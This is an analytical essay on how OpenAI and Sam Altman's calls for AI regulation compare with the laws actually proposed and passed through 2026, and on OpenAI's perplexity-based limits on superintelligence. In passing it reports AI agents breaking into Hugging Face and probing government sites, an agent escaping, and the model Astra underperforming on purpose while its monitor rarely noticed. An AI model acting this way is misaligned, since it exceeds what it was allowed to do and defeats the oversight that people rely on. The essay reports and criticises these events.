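- **Fire alarm:** A frightening but survivable accident might persuade everyone to act, and it is better for that to come years before the real danger than months. The Hugging Face attack is the nearest thing so far to such an alarm, and it held OpenAI up for only a few weeks.

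All three, he added, require the companies and governments to behave well later on, when the stakes and the profits are higher.

Altman later sounded less worried about pace. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, which Windows Central covered in *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we’re ready*, he said that people and societies had turned out to be much more adaptable than expected, and that AGI would go "whooshing by" with less disruption than people imagine. He still expected "some bad stuff to happen". The adoption figures fit his view, but they can't show whether society could adapt to a serious danger it has not yet faced. His conclusion is also convenient for a company that wants to release its next model.

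Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more careful case for calm in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations change will determine the pace of its effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want to know which parts of drug testing could safely go faster. They also accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when people make preserving the status quo a goal in itself.

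Their piece announces a new research organisation and is closer to a manifesto than a study, but the evidence on adoption fits its argument. Firms were slow to take up AI in early 2024, and the journal version of Bick and colleagues' study estimated that only 1 to 7 per cent of American working hours involve AI. If the piece is right, Altman had less reason to fear a sudden upheaval in hospitals and offices, because those institutions have their own constraints that slow change.

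Slow adoption by institutions does much less to delay harm. A teenager can confide in a chatbot without waiting for a school to approve it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone there to adopt them. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this by asking for a broad set of defences, of which making the models themselves safe is only one. They call resilience, roughly society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences today, and they want it to become central. But resilience also depends on institutions changing, which by their own argument happens slowly.

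## The record on regulation, and what Altman asked for

Altman's forecast that regulation would "take time to figure out" was safe, because major laws usually take years. OpenAI spent part of that time arguing against particular laws, which was harder to foresee.

### Laws since the thread

| Measure | What it requires of frontier developers | What happened | Months after the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
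| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | Final approval in May 2024, duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 15, 29, 41 |
| US executive order on AI | Tell the federal government about the training of very large models and share safety test results | President Biden signed it in October 2023, President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 8, 23 |
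| California's SB 1047 | Follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | 19 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state | Newsom signed it in September 2025, in force since January 2026 | 31, 34 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | 34, 46 |

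The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before Altman's thread. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models like GPT-4, and lawmakers had to add them before the Act passed. The strictest duties now apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

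OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before those powers began. Even with them, the Commission might have struggled to act. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, an exemption that may well cover the prototype behind most of the attack. SB 53 is better on this point because it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of models they use only internally and to send summaries to the state. But its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

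The US government was the fastest to act and the fastest to reverse course. Biden issued an executive order, which didn't need a vote in Congress, and Trump revoked it without one on his first day back in office.

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy announced a "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill. None of these proposals had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

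By 4 December there were three more serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
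- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress had passed it that week, those parts would not have applied until mid-2028, more than five years after the thread.

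Altman was right that regulation would take time. The evidence that regulation was "critical" is less direct. No American law required OpenAI to stop training after the Hugging Face attack or set conditions for starting again, so the public had to rely on the company's own judgement. That is a good argument for regulation, but a regulator might also have missed what OpenAI's staff missed for eight weeks.

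### What OpenAI asked for and what it opposed

On 16 May 2023, three months after the thread, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Kennedy, who announced the kill switch bill three years later, asked him what rules he would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts to check developers' compliance.

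Six days later Altman and his fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict the release of models above a threshold of capability or computing power. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much the most capable models improve each year. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits. They judged the risks of "today's systems" to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so the strict rules would not have applied to anything OpenAI was then selling.

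Two days after that, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon said the company had no plans to leave. In June, Billy Perrigo of TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as "high-risk" by default. The company had argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. Parliament's version of the law, which came out that month, did not treat such models as inherently high-risk.

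OpenAI was asking Europe to spare weaker models and the United States to license stronger ones. Those requests are consistent, though convenient for OpenAI, so the critics' case for hypocrisy isn't strong.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to excuse. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, so it spared the small developers that OpenAI had said regulators should leave alone. It also required less than Altman had asked for, since it mandated outside audits but no licence. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic, after winning amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits probably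 outweighed its drawbacks.

Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied with their own letter. They noted that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, and added, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

The preference for federal rules was a respectable reason, since different rules in every state would be a nuisance. But if it had been the main reason, OpenAI should have kept asking Washington for rules at least as strong. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He wanted a single federal framework with a "light touch". Licensing by an agency that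 can withhold a licence is a form of government approval, so within two years Altman had gone from proposing government approval to warning the Senate against it.

Altman may have sincerely changed his mind. Chinese models had improved a great deal by 2025, and a licensing agency may look less appealing after a change of president. His critics would say the change also suited OpenAI, which had a new model to release every few months.

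OpenAI was more accommodating towards the laws that passed. It signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which Meta refused to do. It had campaigned against SB 1047 but did not do the same with SB 53. Instead, it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or an agreement with a federal agency. Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state rules on AI. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money as a private citizen, so it does not strictly count as lobbying by OpenAI.

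### The warnings of 2026

Altman's language grew more cautious again in 2026. In April he wrote in OpenAI's statement of principles that the company might at times have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further. On 2 September, the day before OpenAI released Astra, he told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that progress on safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on. He also said that it had "all gone quite well so far". Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

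On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. He promised to let outside evaluators into his company and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. Altman said OpenAI would match the pledge, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (NPR, 2026) reported that Altman also said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 over safety. By the next day he had welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", and he thought companies need not wait for a law or a waiver to start, according to *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026).

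On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risk and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify that others were complying. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted these standards to leave room for new companies and open models. OpenAI had called for a US-led coalition to do this, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026).

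The United States was not keen to lead it. Trump had told the UN the day before that his country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Later that week he said America would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. He had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI's dangers, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

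Trump's administration has since done more than his remarks suggest. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. If so, American developers already face something like the approval Altman called disastrous in 2025, but it depends on the will of a president who has called fears about AI a hoax.

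### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people's control of the future is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than have people lose that control, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

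Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on a common measure of their models' capability and a series of thresholds along it. A company could move past a threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman want shared limits because a cautious company that stopped alone would fall behind. They suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

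For the measure they favour perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that really came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

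perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity has a practical advantage for this purpose. A company needs to know before a training run whether the resulting model will cross a limit, and how well a model will predict text is easier to forecast, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, than the dangerous abilities the limit is meant to prevent. But two models with equal perplexity can behave very differently once their developers have trained them further by trial and error, given them tools and set hundreds of copies to work together. Companies would also have to test their models on the same texts, using only texts that no model had seen in training.

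Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far a model is ahead of people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people compete with language models at guessing the next piece of a text. People lost even to small models that nobody would call intelligent. A limit "relative to people" would need some other comparison.

Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen if one did not. Where to set the first limit may already be an urgent question. If people must be able to monitor a model before its developer goes further, a strict regulator could argue that OpenAI had passed the first limit before proposing it, because its monitor so rarely caught Astra underperforming on purpose.

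Altman had answered the other two questions in 2023, when he wanted an agency to check compliance and revoke the licence of any company that broke the rules. The new proposal is weaker in that respect, although at the UN he did ask for standards that countries could verify. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a company that publicly accepts the principle will find it harder to reject a law that applies it. But the proposal would not stop any training run until someone specifies the number, the inspector and the penalty.

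### The charge of self-interest

Altman's critics make two accusations. One is that his warnings are advertising, since a product that frightens its maker must be powerful. The "sobering" interview supports this accusation. Just before a launch, Altman asked people to take OpenAI's word that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming. Four days later, he told the same reporter that Astra gave anyone starting a company "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* noted that OpenAI needs people to believe both messages.

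Critics also accuse Altman of wanting rules that suit OpenAI. Licences and audits are harder for a small company to afford than a large one, and a shared limit would protect any leader that feared being overtaken. The Next Web added that a company that warns about its own products is harder to legislate against. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to slow down if they were worried and to stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected they feared lawsuits if their models enabled a serious cyberattack. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarked sarcastically that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it.

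Altman was warning about superhuman AI and asking for a regulator in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI product to advertise. This is good evidence against the claim that he invented the danger to sell ChatGPT. It doesn't explain the timing of each later warning, and he could sincerely believe in the danger while also benefiting from warning about it. He told the senators in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but as its chief executive he could still want the company to succeed.

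OpenAI also points to its pause in training in September 2026, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't easily check this, and OpenAI was still among the top three developers in November. The pause also followed an escape by one of its own agents, so it is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to accidents than that it slows down to prevent them. In the week before the Security Council meeting, as ABC News noted, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models, days after calling for a slower pace. Still, a company interested only in publicity would not have stopped training its best models or put off a share sale.

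The charge that Altman's warnings are advertising therefore explains some of their timing but little of what he says. The evidence so far also counts against the idea that warnings keep legislators away, since the strongest federal bills yet came three months after the September warnings.

The charge about rules has more support. OpenAI has tended to favour regulation that was general or applied to future models, and to resist or soften specific bills that were about to bind it. It wanted a licensing agency when Congress had no bill to create one, opposed SB 1047 when it was close to passing, and was milder about SB 53, which mainly required transparency about things OpenAI already published. The pattern has exceptions, such as the European code, and it doesn't show that Altman's concern is false, but it makes his general statements poor evidence of what OpenAI will accept. The company's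 position on the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts will be better evidence, because both would give a regulator powers close to those Altman asked for in May 2023.
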